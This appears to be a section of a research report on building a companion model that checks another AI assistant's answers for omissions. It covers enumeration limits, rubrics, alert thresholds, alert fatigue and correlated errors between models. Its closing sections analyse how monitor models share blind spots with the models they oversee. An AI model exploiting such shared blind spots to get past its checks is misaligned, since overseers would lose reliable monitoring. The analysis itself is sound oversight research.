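Language models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on tasks with known answers in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. In one task, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or wrote out every word that fitted the rule. The researchers scored both methods with F1, the measure that AbsenceBench used. The table gives results for the largest open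 model they tested, Qwen2.5-72B.

| Task | Judging (F1) | Listing (F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a rule | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Numbers that fit a rule | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Synonyms for a given meaning | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Tests that accept correct programs | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Increasing model size alone did not remove the gap. On the word rules, it was 0.34 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.29 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The models also understood the rules, because three of them scored at least 0.98 when they could write the rule as a short program.

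The synonym task is the closest to the mortgage question, because the model has to think of the candidates itself. The measured gap is probably too large, since the dictionary database used as the answer key lacks some synonyms. Even so, the model listed only 58% of the synonyms that the database does contain. The programming task is the least relevant, because the models mostly failed it by inventing requirements or miscalculating what a program should return.

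Chen and colleagues then asked models to correct a drafted list of synonyms, which is closer to a companion checker's job. Some lists were complete, some contained two wrong words, and some lacked two correct ones. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model found 37.5% of the missing words, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to each complete list.

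GPT-5.1 seemed to do far better, but partly because it often changed lists that were already correct. On the word rules, where it could see all 15 candidates, it caught 94% of the extras and 64% of the omissions, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, though the latter could be due to chance. On synonyms, GPT-5.1 added words to complete lists more often than it recovered missing ones.

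When an answer leaves something out, the reviewer has nothing on the page to test. Even a reviewer with perfect judgement could not confirm that a list was complete without knowing how many items it should have or testing every possible item.

Reasoning at length before answering nearly closed the gap between listing and judging on the word rules. GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, almost equal to its judging score, and Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well. Both models could apply the rule to each word in turn. On writing program tests, reasoning cut Claude's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1. A model can't generate the considerations in a mortgage decision by applying a rule to a list of candidates, so the word-rule result may not carry over to such questions. The researchers did not test reasoning on synonyms, which also lack such a rule.

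These tasks all involve words, numbers or code rather than advice. The reviewers worked alone, and in the synonym test they saw only the task and the drafted list. Chen and colleagues did not try giving them search results, a checklist of categories or help from other models, all of which a companion checker could have.

### What the checker and other models already know

Models have similar trouble working out the criteria for a good answer to an ordinary request. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers. For each request, people who saw only the request wrote a *rubric*, a list of criteria for marking an answer. Five automated methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria the methods generated matched none of the human ones. The method that recovered the most started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

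One request in the collection was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required an answer to ask for the missing interest rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. A checker could make the same mistake with the mortgage answer by confirming only that 36 times £150 is £5,400.

These percentages may make models look worse than they are. The researchers chose hard cases, some of the criteria concern tone or safety rather than missing facts, and a model's criterion that matches none of the annotators' may be a sensible one they left out. Still, the human rubrics helped Gemini 3 Flash, which picked the better answer in a pair 85% of the time with them and 58% of the time with its own criteria.

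Asking the same model again adds little. When GPT-4o mini wrote 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy at picking the better answer fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Chen and colleagues found that ten varied attempts by one model together contained at most 55% of the correct items. Having the model filter its own suggestions did not reliably beat a single attempt.

Asking several models should produce a wider range of items than asking only one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that the criteria one model writes are fairly consistent but that criteria from different models vary widely. A second model might therefore suggest set-up costs when the first does not. The checker would still have to decide which suggestions belong on the list. Counting how many models suggested each item is a poor way to decide, because only one model may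 suggest the most important item and all of them may omit another.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents OmissionDetector, an agent that reads a patient's question and a chatbot's answer, with no source to check the answer against. It lists missing information that could lead to harm and gives an explanation, a harm level and a confidence score for each item. A critic comments on the list, and the detector revises it. A reviewer ends the exchange when the critic approves or after a fixed number of rounds.

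The critic's published prompt covers the explanations and harm levels of the listed items, but not whether the list is incomplete. The detector is prompted to look for the smallest omission that could cause even a very low level of harm. That may suit researchers who want to find every possible problem, but a live checker with the same instruction would probably overwhelm its users with flags.

Liu and colleagues found that conclusions could depend on which model did the evaluating, and two evaluators could even give opposite results that were both statistically significant. They recommend using several evaluators and publishing how well they agree. The evaluators' average Cohen's kappa was only 0.118, but this measured agreement on the type of treatment advice in each answer (home care, a clinic visit, or resources such as tests), not on omissions. The number of omissions found also varied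 with the models involved, and the researchers had no clinicians' labels to show which evaluator was right. The three models they compared had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so stronger models may agree more.

### What a web search can add

When a question comes without sources, a checker can search the web for texts to compare the answer with. Dejl, Barry and colleagues compared three methods of finding information that is in a set of background texts but missing from an answer in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025). They tried each method with five open models, then manually checked 50 outputs from the best version of each method.

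| Strategy | How it finds a gap | Outputs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment between statements | Splits the answer and the texts into single statements, then tests whether the answer's statements imply each relevant one from the texts | 48% |
| Question-and-answer comparison | Turns the content into questions, answers them from the answer and from each text, then compares the results | 66% |
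| End-to-end prompting | Gives one model the question, texts and answer, and asks it to list the covered and missing facts | 88% |

The manual check used WikiContradict, a collection of contradictory Wikipedia passages with answers that reflect known parts of those passages. In the larger automatic test on the same collection, end-to-end prompting did better than question-and-answer comparison with four of the five models, with no clear difference for the fifth. On ConflictBank, which has longer texts, question-and-answer comparison did better with three models and end-to-end prompting with one. With long texts, end-to-end prompting sometimes failed to recognise the same fact when it was worded differently. Question-and-answer comparison also depended less on the choice of model, so it may be safer for a developer who expects to change models.

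Entailment came last with every model on both collections, probably because it compares statements without their context. It also takes a lot of computation. For an answer with *a* statements and texts with *t* relevant statements, it needs 2*at* + *t*(*t* − 1) comparisons, or 2,360 for ten statements in the answer and 40 in the texts.

The success of end-to-end prompting seems to conflict with the finding by Fox and colleagues that asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. But Dejl's prompt differed in requiring the model to write out the covered and missing facts, which is already a simple form of enumeration. The gaps were probably also easier to spot, because when an answer gives only one side of a contradiction, the texts make the missing side obvious.

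The three strategies assume that the texts contain everything important and are reliable. If no page the checker finds mentions set-up costs, the checker will not list them, and if a page contains a false claim, the checker may report that claim as missing. The strategies also do not establish how much an answer lacks. Dejl and colleagues applied two of them to answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum, with three web texts for each question. The most complete model covered 71% of the relevant content when measured by question-and-answer comparison and 83% when measured by end-to-end prompting. Neither figure measures how much of the missing content the person asking would have needed.

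Search is most useful for facts that change, such as current mortgage rates. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had a model research professional finance questions and write rubrics, backing every expected value with a cited source or a calculation. A model from another company then reopened the sources and repeated the calculations. Across three benchmarks, these rubrics matched 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria, including the expected value, compared with 33% to 46% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step.

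Naming the criteria was much easier than supplying the values. When a match needed only the right criterion, the simpler methods covered 47% to 95% of the experts' lists. This is encouraging for a companion checker because many flags don't need a value. For example, "Ask your lender what the fee is" is useful advice even if the checker can't supply the amount. The full research process takes longer and costs more than a single model call, so it is hard to use while someone is reading an answer. The paper's lead authors work at LinqAlpha, a finance AI company.

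### Lists that experts write in advance

Experts can supply considerations that a model overlooks and say how much each one matters. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 questions in finance and law, each with 10 to 30 weighted criteria. A weight of 8 to 10 marks something an adequate answer must contain, 4 to 7 something that makes it materially better, and 1 to 3 an optional detail. Negative weights penalise undesirable content, such as a discussion of an irrelevant tax provision. A checker could use the weights to separate serious gaps from trivial ones.

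Independent experts marked each criterion as valid or not, and agreement was 93.9%. This good result mainly shows that the listed criteria belong there, because the figure would be just as high if both experts had overlooked something. Lee and colleagues confirmed errors in some finance rubrics written by experts, and three analysts from their own company preferred the generated rubrics in a blind comparison.

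Nobody can write a rubric for every question in advance, so a checker would have to adapt one written for a similar question. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote more human-like rubrics when they first retrieved similar examples. But that may not be enough to find real omissions. The checklist method that DeLucia and colleagues tried on patients' questions also used similar examples and did no better than chance.

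A rubric also fits a particular time and place. New data can make its figures out of date, and legal and financial rules vary so much between jurisdictions that Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the relevant one in each question. The homeowner's question does not mention a country.

### How the user's circumstances change the list

Some of the most important items depend on facts that only the user has. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much such facts matter for advice on health and personal finance, including debt and home ownership. They had another AI model rate the safety of answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale of 1 to 7. It rated each answer once for a generic user and again for specific people, whose profiles professionals had written.

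The answers averaged about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and scored 5 or 6 for people with few vulnerabilities. They averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, who might have a combination of low income, heavy debt, illness and isolation. A checker that assumes an average user would therefore tend to miss gaps for the people whom bad advice could hurt most. The study was exploratory and measured safety rather than omissions. The researchers also did not validate the AI judge's ratings against human ratings on a large scale.

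In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether it helps when users mention their circumstances in the question. They added one, three or five personal facts to each question, choosing either facts that users said they would disclose or facts that professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the generic and the personal ratings.

The mortgage question shows why. The table gives a list that a checker might put together, how the answer compares with it, and the flags that could result.

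| Item | Where it could come from | In the answer? | Candidate flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for leaving early | Model's knowledge; the amount comes from the lender | Yes, without an amount | "Ask your lender for the exact fee." |
| Cost of setting up a new loan | Model's knowledge or an expert's list | No | "Add the cost of setting up the new loan to the fee." |
| Current rates | Web search | Yes, as an assumption | None, if the assumed rate is realistic |
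| Length of the new loan | Expert's list | No | "If the new loan runs for longer, you may pay more interest overall." |
| Plans to move | User | No | "If you may move within three years, check that you would recover the costs first." |
| Approval for a new loan | User | No | "If your income has fallen, check that you qualify before paying to leave." |

If the fee is £3,000 and a new loan costs £1,200 to set up, switching costs £4,200, which savings of £150 a month recover in 28 months. Someone who keeps the new loan for the full 36 months gains £1,200, so leaving out the set-up cost made the answer too optimistic but did not make its advice wrong. Someone who sells the house and repays the loan after 18 months has saved only £2,700 and loses £1,500, so the serious omission was the question about moving.

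A fee of £4,500 changes the order again. The assistant's method shows a gain of £900 for someone who stays, but including the set-up cost turns this into a loss of £300. Which gap matters most depends on both the fee and the homeowner's plans. Without that information, the checker could show several conditional flags, or it could ask, "Do you expect to move in the next three years?" and drop the flag about moving if the answer is no.

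## Deciding when to warn: detection, false alarms and base rates

A checker that finds several possible gaps in an answer must then decide whether any of them justifies interrupting the user. The list for the mortgage answer produced five candidate flags, and a homeowner who saw five flags under every answer about money would probably stop reading them. The decision depends on how likely a gap is to be real and how a correct or mistaken warning would affect the user.

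### How often a flag is right

Detection and false-alarm rates measure how often a checker flags answers that researchers already know to be incomplete or complete. A user who sees a flag doesn't know which kind of answer they have, and wants to know how likely it is that something is missing. Estimating this also requires the *base rate*, which here is the share of all answers that have a material omission.

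Call the base rate *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Correct flags then make up a share *pd* of all answers, and false alarms make up (1 − *p*)*f*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the correct flags by all flags:

chance that a flag is right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same reasoning gives the chance that an unflagged answer still has an omission:

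*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The single prompt with reasoning that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes had a detection rate of 36.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. The table applies those rates to 1,000 answers at two base rates chosen only for illustration.

| | 30% of answers have an omission | 5% of answers have an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers | 300 | 50 |
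| Incomplete answers flagged | 111 | 18 |
| Complete answers flagged | 43 | 59 |
| Flags that are right | 72% | 24% |
| Unflagged answers that still have an omission | 22% | 3% |

The checker has the same error rates in both columns. At the 5% base rate, complete answers outnumber incomplete ones by 19 to 1, so most flags come from the small share of complete answers that the checker wrongly flags. With these error rates, most flags are right only if more than about 14% of answers have an omission. The 3% in the bottom row is also less reassuring than it looks, because the risk was only 5% before the checker ran. The absence of a flag lowers that risk by about a third.

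The base rate of omissions is uncertain and surely varies by subject. European broadcasters found significant missing context in 14% of assistants' news answers, and at that rate about half of the flags would be right. Among the real clinical notes, 87 of 565 (15%) had a confirmed omission, but such figures depend heavily on what counts as an omission. When Fox and colleagues changed how strictly they judged errors of all kinds, the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A developer could therefore make a checker's flags look more accurate by counting trivial gaps as omissions.

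The error rates are uncertain too. The 6.2% comes from 7 false alarms on 112 good notes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1% to 12.3%. At a 5% base rate, that range alone would put the share of correct flags between 14% and 39%. The share could be as low as 9% if the checker behaved as the single prompt did on real scribes' notes before the researchers reset its threshold.

The formula also counts a flag as right whenever the answer has an omission, even if the flag names the wrong one. Fox and colleagues' pipeline names the missing fact, but the single prompt does not. With 24.6% detection and 2.7% false alarms, 32% of the pipeline's flags would be right at a 5% base rate. If about three quarters of those named the right omission, as on real notes, only about a quarter of all its flags would tell the user what was missing.

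### How sure the checker should be

Whether a 24% chance of being right is good enough depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the probability that a particular gap is real, *B* the benefit of a correct warning and *C* the cost of a false one. Showing the flag gains *B* with probability *q* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *q*, while showing nothing gains and loses nothing. The flag is worth showing when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which rearranges to:

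*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In the ibuprofen example, a correct flag about blood thinners might prevent a serious bleed, while a false one might waste a few seconds of reading. If the benefit of a correct flag is 99 times the harm of a false one, the threshold is 1 in 100, and a flag with a 24% chance of being right is well above it. The threshold is higher when someone asks for a film to watch this evening and the assistant recommends one without mentioning that it lasts three hours. If the benefit of knowing this is twice the harm of a needless flag, the threshold is one in three, so a flag should appear if it is 72% likely to be right but not if it is 24% likely.

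*B* and *C* are hard to estimate. A false warning about a drug may waste only a few seconds, but it does far more harm if it leads someone to stop a medicine they need. Raising *C* from 1 to 20 in the ibuprofen example moves the threshold from 1% to about 17%. If only one user in ten acts on the warning, *B* falls to a tenth of its former value and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%.

The rule has to apply to a specific gap rather than to the answer as a whole. Even at the lower base rate, 3% of unflagged answers have an omission, which is above the 1% threshold for drugs, so a rule applied to whole answers would require the checker to put a warning on every answer about drugs. Such a vague warning would have almost no benefit.

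### Choosing among several gaps

When an answer has several possible gaps, the checker can calculate the average gain from each flag, *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*, discard any below zero and rank the rest. The table shows the results for the mortgage answer, using invented values and *C* = 1 for every false flag.

| Gap | Chance that it matters to this user | Benefit if it does | Average gain from a flag |
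|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to move | 30% | 15 | 3.8 |
| Cost of setting up a new loan | 90% | 4 | 3.5 |
| Approval for a new loan | 10% | 20 | 1.1 |
| Length of the new loan | 40% | 1 | −0.2 |

Ranking by severity alone would put the approval flag first, since a homeowner who pays to leave one loan and can't get another is in serious trouble, while ranking by likelihood alone would put the set-up cost first. With a limit of two flags per answer, the checker would show the flags about moving and set-up costs. The approval flag passes the threshold on its own, but the calculation treats flags as independent, so it doesn't account for the chance that a third flag may distract the reader from the other two.

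Restricting flags to critical facts also reduces false alarms, because each additional fact checked is another chance for error. Suppose a checker tests 38 facts, the average in Fox and colleagues' pipeline, and wrongly marks each one absent 1% of the time. If those mistakes are independent, 32% of complete answers (1 − 0.99³⁸) will get at least one false flag. At a 5% base rate, letting less serious facts trigger flags as well would cut the share of flags that are correct from 32% to 8%.

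*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team in Kenya set warning thresholds for a tool in daily use. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' records during visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. A red alert was a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge, a yellow alert was a bell they could open or ignore, and a green one was a tick. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for missing parts of the patient's history. Asking for this information was reasonable, but recording all of it would have changed the clinics' record-keeping too drastically, so the team relaxed the standard. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them.

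Independent physicians later found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the final alert about the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. A green alert was an even poorer guarantee for treatment, where the error rate was 33.6%. For the choice of tests, the colours did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. These figures cover clinicians' errors of all kinds, not an AI's omissions, and the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

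### Alert fatigue and habituation

People who see many unhelpful alerts may start ignoring useful ones, a problem called *alert fatigue*. Hospitals have studied it for years because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate may mean that doctors ignore useful warnings or that the warnings are unhelpful.

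Doctors sometimes act on an alert even though they override it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert and then order a heart tracing because of it. Doctors may also have information that the software has not taken into account. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts about painkillers that might not suit a patient's genes. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such painkillers before and about 96% otherwise, perhaps because earlier use suggested that the patient could tolerate them. Someone who knows that they don't take a blood thinner likewise has good reason to dismiss the ibuprofen flag. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*,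 a review from October 2026, therefore advises hospitals to track the reasons for overrides, response times and later safety as well as the override rate.

Clinicians do not always follow good alerts, however. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with more than 9,000 patients. Experts judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought that only 28.4% of these decisions were justified. The tool did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

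In the earlier rollout that Korom and colleagues studied, 35% to 40% of visits at first ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. That fell to about 20% after the team made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how their record compared with their peers'. A person using a checker at home wouldn't get that coaching.

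Dividing alerts into tiers protects users' attention, but the less intrusive tiers may have very little effect. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in August 2026, mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99% (517 of 52,146). The hospital used reminders for some lower-risk problems, so the difference is not entirely due to how the alerts looked.

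Reviews of other kinds of alert are also discouraging. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, from March 2026, covers 48 studies of alerts from patients' monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff turned alarms off.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, when people have too much work and too many alerts to sort through. The other is desensitisation, when they see the same alert repeatedly. Limiting the number of flags per answer addresses overload, but it doesn't stop a blood-thinner flag from appearing under every question about painkillers. To prevent that repetition, the checker would have to remember which flags the user has already seen.

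Desensitisation, or *habituation*, can begin very quickly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people's response to a security warning weakened by the second viewing and kept falling with repetition. The paper adds that habituation can spread between similar systems, so people who have learned to ignore warnings from other software may also ignore a new checker's flags.

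Browser warnings have been studied on a much larger scale. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded over 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, whereas a certificate warning often meant only that a harmless site was misconfigured. People may have learned which warnings to believe, although the warnings also differed in design and in the danger they described.

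Chrome users clicked past 81.8% of the most common type of certificate warning and 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked past the most common type faster, which is consistent with habituation. Users opened the "Help me understand" explanation only 1.6% of the time. Browsers have since changed, but a companion checker should probably put the essential fact in the flag rather than behind a link.

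### When the flag should appear

Assistants usually stream their answers, showing the text as they generate it. A checker usually has no reason to wait before flagging a wrong dose, but a fact missing from an unfinished answer may still appear. If the checker flags the lack of a blood-thinner warning after the second sentence and the assistant gives that warning in the fourth, the flag was a false alarm that a short wait would have prevented.

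Warning too late is also risky. Penda's team first tried running AI Consult when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. The team eventually ran the check whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field and moved on. It also chose a fast model over slower reasoning models and got the average response time below three seconds. A companion checker would find it harder to give up reasoning for speed, since the single prompt relied on lengthy reasoning.

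To save time, a model can list the necessary facts from the user's question while the answer streams, and the checker can then compare the finished answer with that list. Starting early doesn't make the list worse, because the model that writes it should not see the answer anyway. For severe risks, the checker could show a warning such as "If you take a blood thinner, speak to a pharmacist" without waiting for the answer to finish. The assistant might go on to say the same thing, but repeating it would do little harm compared with a user acting on the first line of the answer before seeing a warning.

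Studies of programmers support waiting for a natural break. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as an AI tool offered 229 unrequested suggestions. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they committed a finished piece of code, and dismissed 62% of those that appeared mid-task, such as after they rejected an AI edit. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53.3% of 398 interventions, ignored or missed 34.7% and found 12.1% disruptive. Interventions between tasks generally worked best, but those that appeared whenever someone completed a block of code were too frequent, and programmers ignored about half of them. Waiting may help less when users are reading an answer, because that takes much less time than programming.

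Placement can make an early flag less disruptive. Writers studied in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) found AI suggestions less intrusive when they appeared at the side and faded if ignored. Fading would suit the flag about a long film, but a warning about bleeding should stay until the user dismisses it.

The checker also needs to show when it has finished. Before AI Consult had a green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. For a companion checker, "Check finished" would be safer wording than "Nothing missing", because many unflagged answers may still have omissions.

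The remaining option is to show flags only on request. This nearly eliminates interruptions, so it suits minor gaps such as the length of the new mortgage. But the first version of AI Consult worked this way, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The person with the sore back would have even less reason to press a button, because the ibuprofen answer looks complete.

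## When both models miss the same thing

A checker will probably catch fewer omissions in use than its test results suggest. Fox and colleagues measured most of their detection rates by deleting facts from good clinical notes, so the gaps did not depend on what AI models tend to overlook. In use, another AI model leaves the gaps, and a checker similar to that model may well overlook the same facts.

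### How often both models miss

Suppose the primary assistant misses a needed fact in a share *a* of cases, and the companion checker, working alone, would miss it in a share *b*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the models miss exactly the same facts. Then:

chance that both miss = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The first term, *ab*, is the chance that both models miss if their misses are independent. The second is the excess caused by correlation. Because *r* is defined as this excess divided by the product of the standard deviations of the two models' misses, √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)), multiplying *r* by that product gives the excess.

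If each model misses 30% of needed facts, *ab* is 9% and the square root is 0.21. A correlation of 0.4 adds 8.4 percentage points, so both models miss the same 17.4% of needed facts. That is 58% of the 30% that the primary assistant misses. A companion that finds 70% of needed facts on its own would therefore catch only 42% of the primary's omissions.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Primary's omissions that the companion also misses |
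|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 30% |
| 0.21 | 13.4% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 58% |
| 0.56 | 20.8% | 69% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 100% |

Most evidence about *r* comes from multiple-choice questions and models' verdicts on other models' answers, so it shows how often two models are wrong together, not how often they leave out the same fact. The correlation for omissions could be higher, because models may treat the same facts as obvious, or lower, because an answer to an open question can omit many more things than a multiple-choice question has wrong options.

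*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to a checker's task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each, one of them missing functionality. In one round of reviews, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed the same 65 errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. Those counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two reviewers' misses.

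This estimate is rough: it compares two reviewers rather than a writer and a checker, and only a fifth of the errors were omissions. Across all rounds, the two reviewers found 19% and 21% of the missing functionality, compared with 48% and 58% of the factual errors. A program determined which errors each review had found, and nobody checked the results by hand. Song also could not verify the same-model reviews against the model's raw output.

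### How alike models' errors are

The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

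For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which any two good models would show. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. These percentages don't account for how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of *r*.

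Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, but had no clear effect on the résumé ratings. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Someone who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than they expect.

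A different brand may be even weaker evidence that two models will make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between AI judges' errors directly, by asking the judges to pick the better of two answers and comparing their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

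To derive that figure, suppose the errors of *n* judges have the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ten judges and the unrounded correlation ρ of 0.206, the effective number of judges is 10/2.85, or 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/ρ, about 4.9. Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure describes how much information the panel loses and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

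*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a greater loss. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and together they were worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators were divided on some items, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings. Still, when several checkers flag nothing, a user should not count each one as a separate reassurance.

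### Why a better companion may add less

The strongest models in Hossain and colleagues' study shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hard questions do not seem to explain this, since adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among the strong models. The correlation between a strong model and a small one was only 0.07.

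The table uses the joint-miss formula to show how this could affect a companion. It assumes the primary assistant is right 92% of the time and uses the study's average accuracies and correlations. An "objection" means the companion chooses the other answer.

| | Strong companion | Small companion |
|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone | 92% | 66% |
| Correlation with the primary's errors | 0.56 | 0.07 |
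| Primary's errors it objects to | 40% | 55% |
| Primary's correct choices it objects to | 4% | 33% |
| Objections that are right | 50% | 13% |

The small companion catches more of the primary's errors, but seven in eight of its objections are mistaken. It catches 55% of the errors, only slightly more than the half a coin toss would catch. Low correlation between the two models' errors is useful only if the companion is also accurate enough to keep false alarms down, although weaker models have worked as monitors in some trials of live warnings.

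Building a checker differently does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models at scoring essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong score in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

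Some of these may not have been real errors. Of the 72 confident errors Jev made on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The models also may not have known conventions that the raters followed. The overlap still limited what a second model could add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of the three language models. Even when they chose the confidence threshold in hindsight, the system that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

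### Why models share mistakes

Models probably miss the same things partly because they learn from much of the same text. Developers also train models on other models' output. The Decider's training code, for example, uses GPT-5.6-sol to label examples. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The study did not establish the cause of this association.

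Models may also share a weakness because they work in similar ways. If Fu and colleagues are right that the attention mechanism represents missing text poorly, most current models will have this problem whatever they were trained on.

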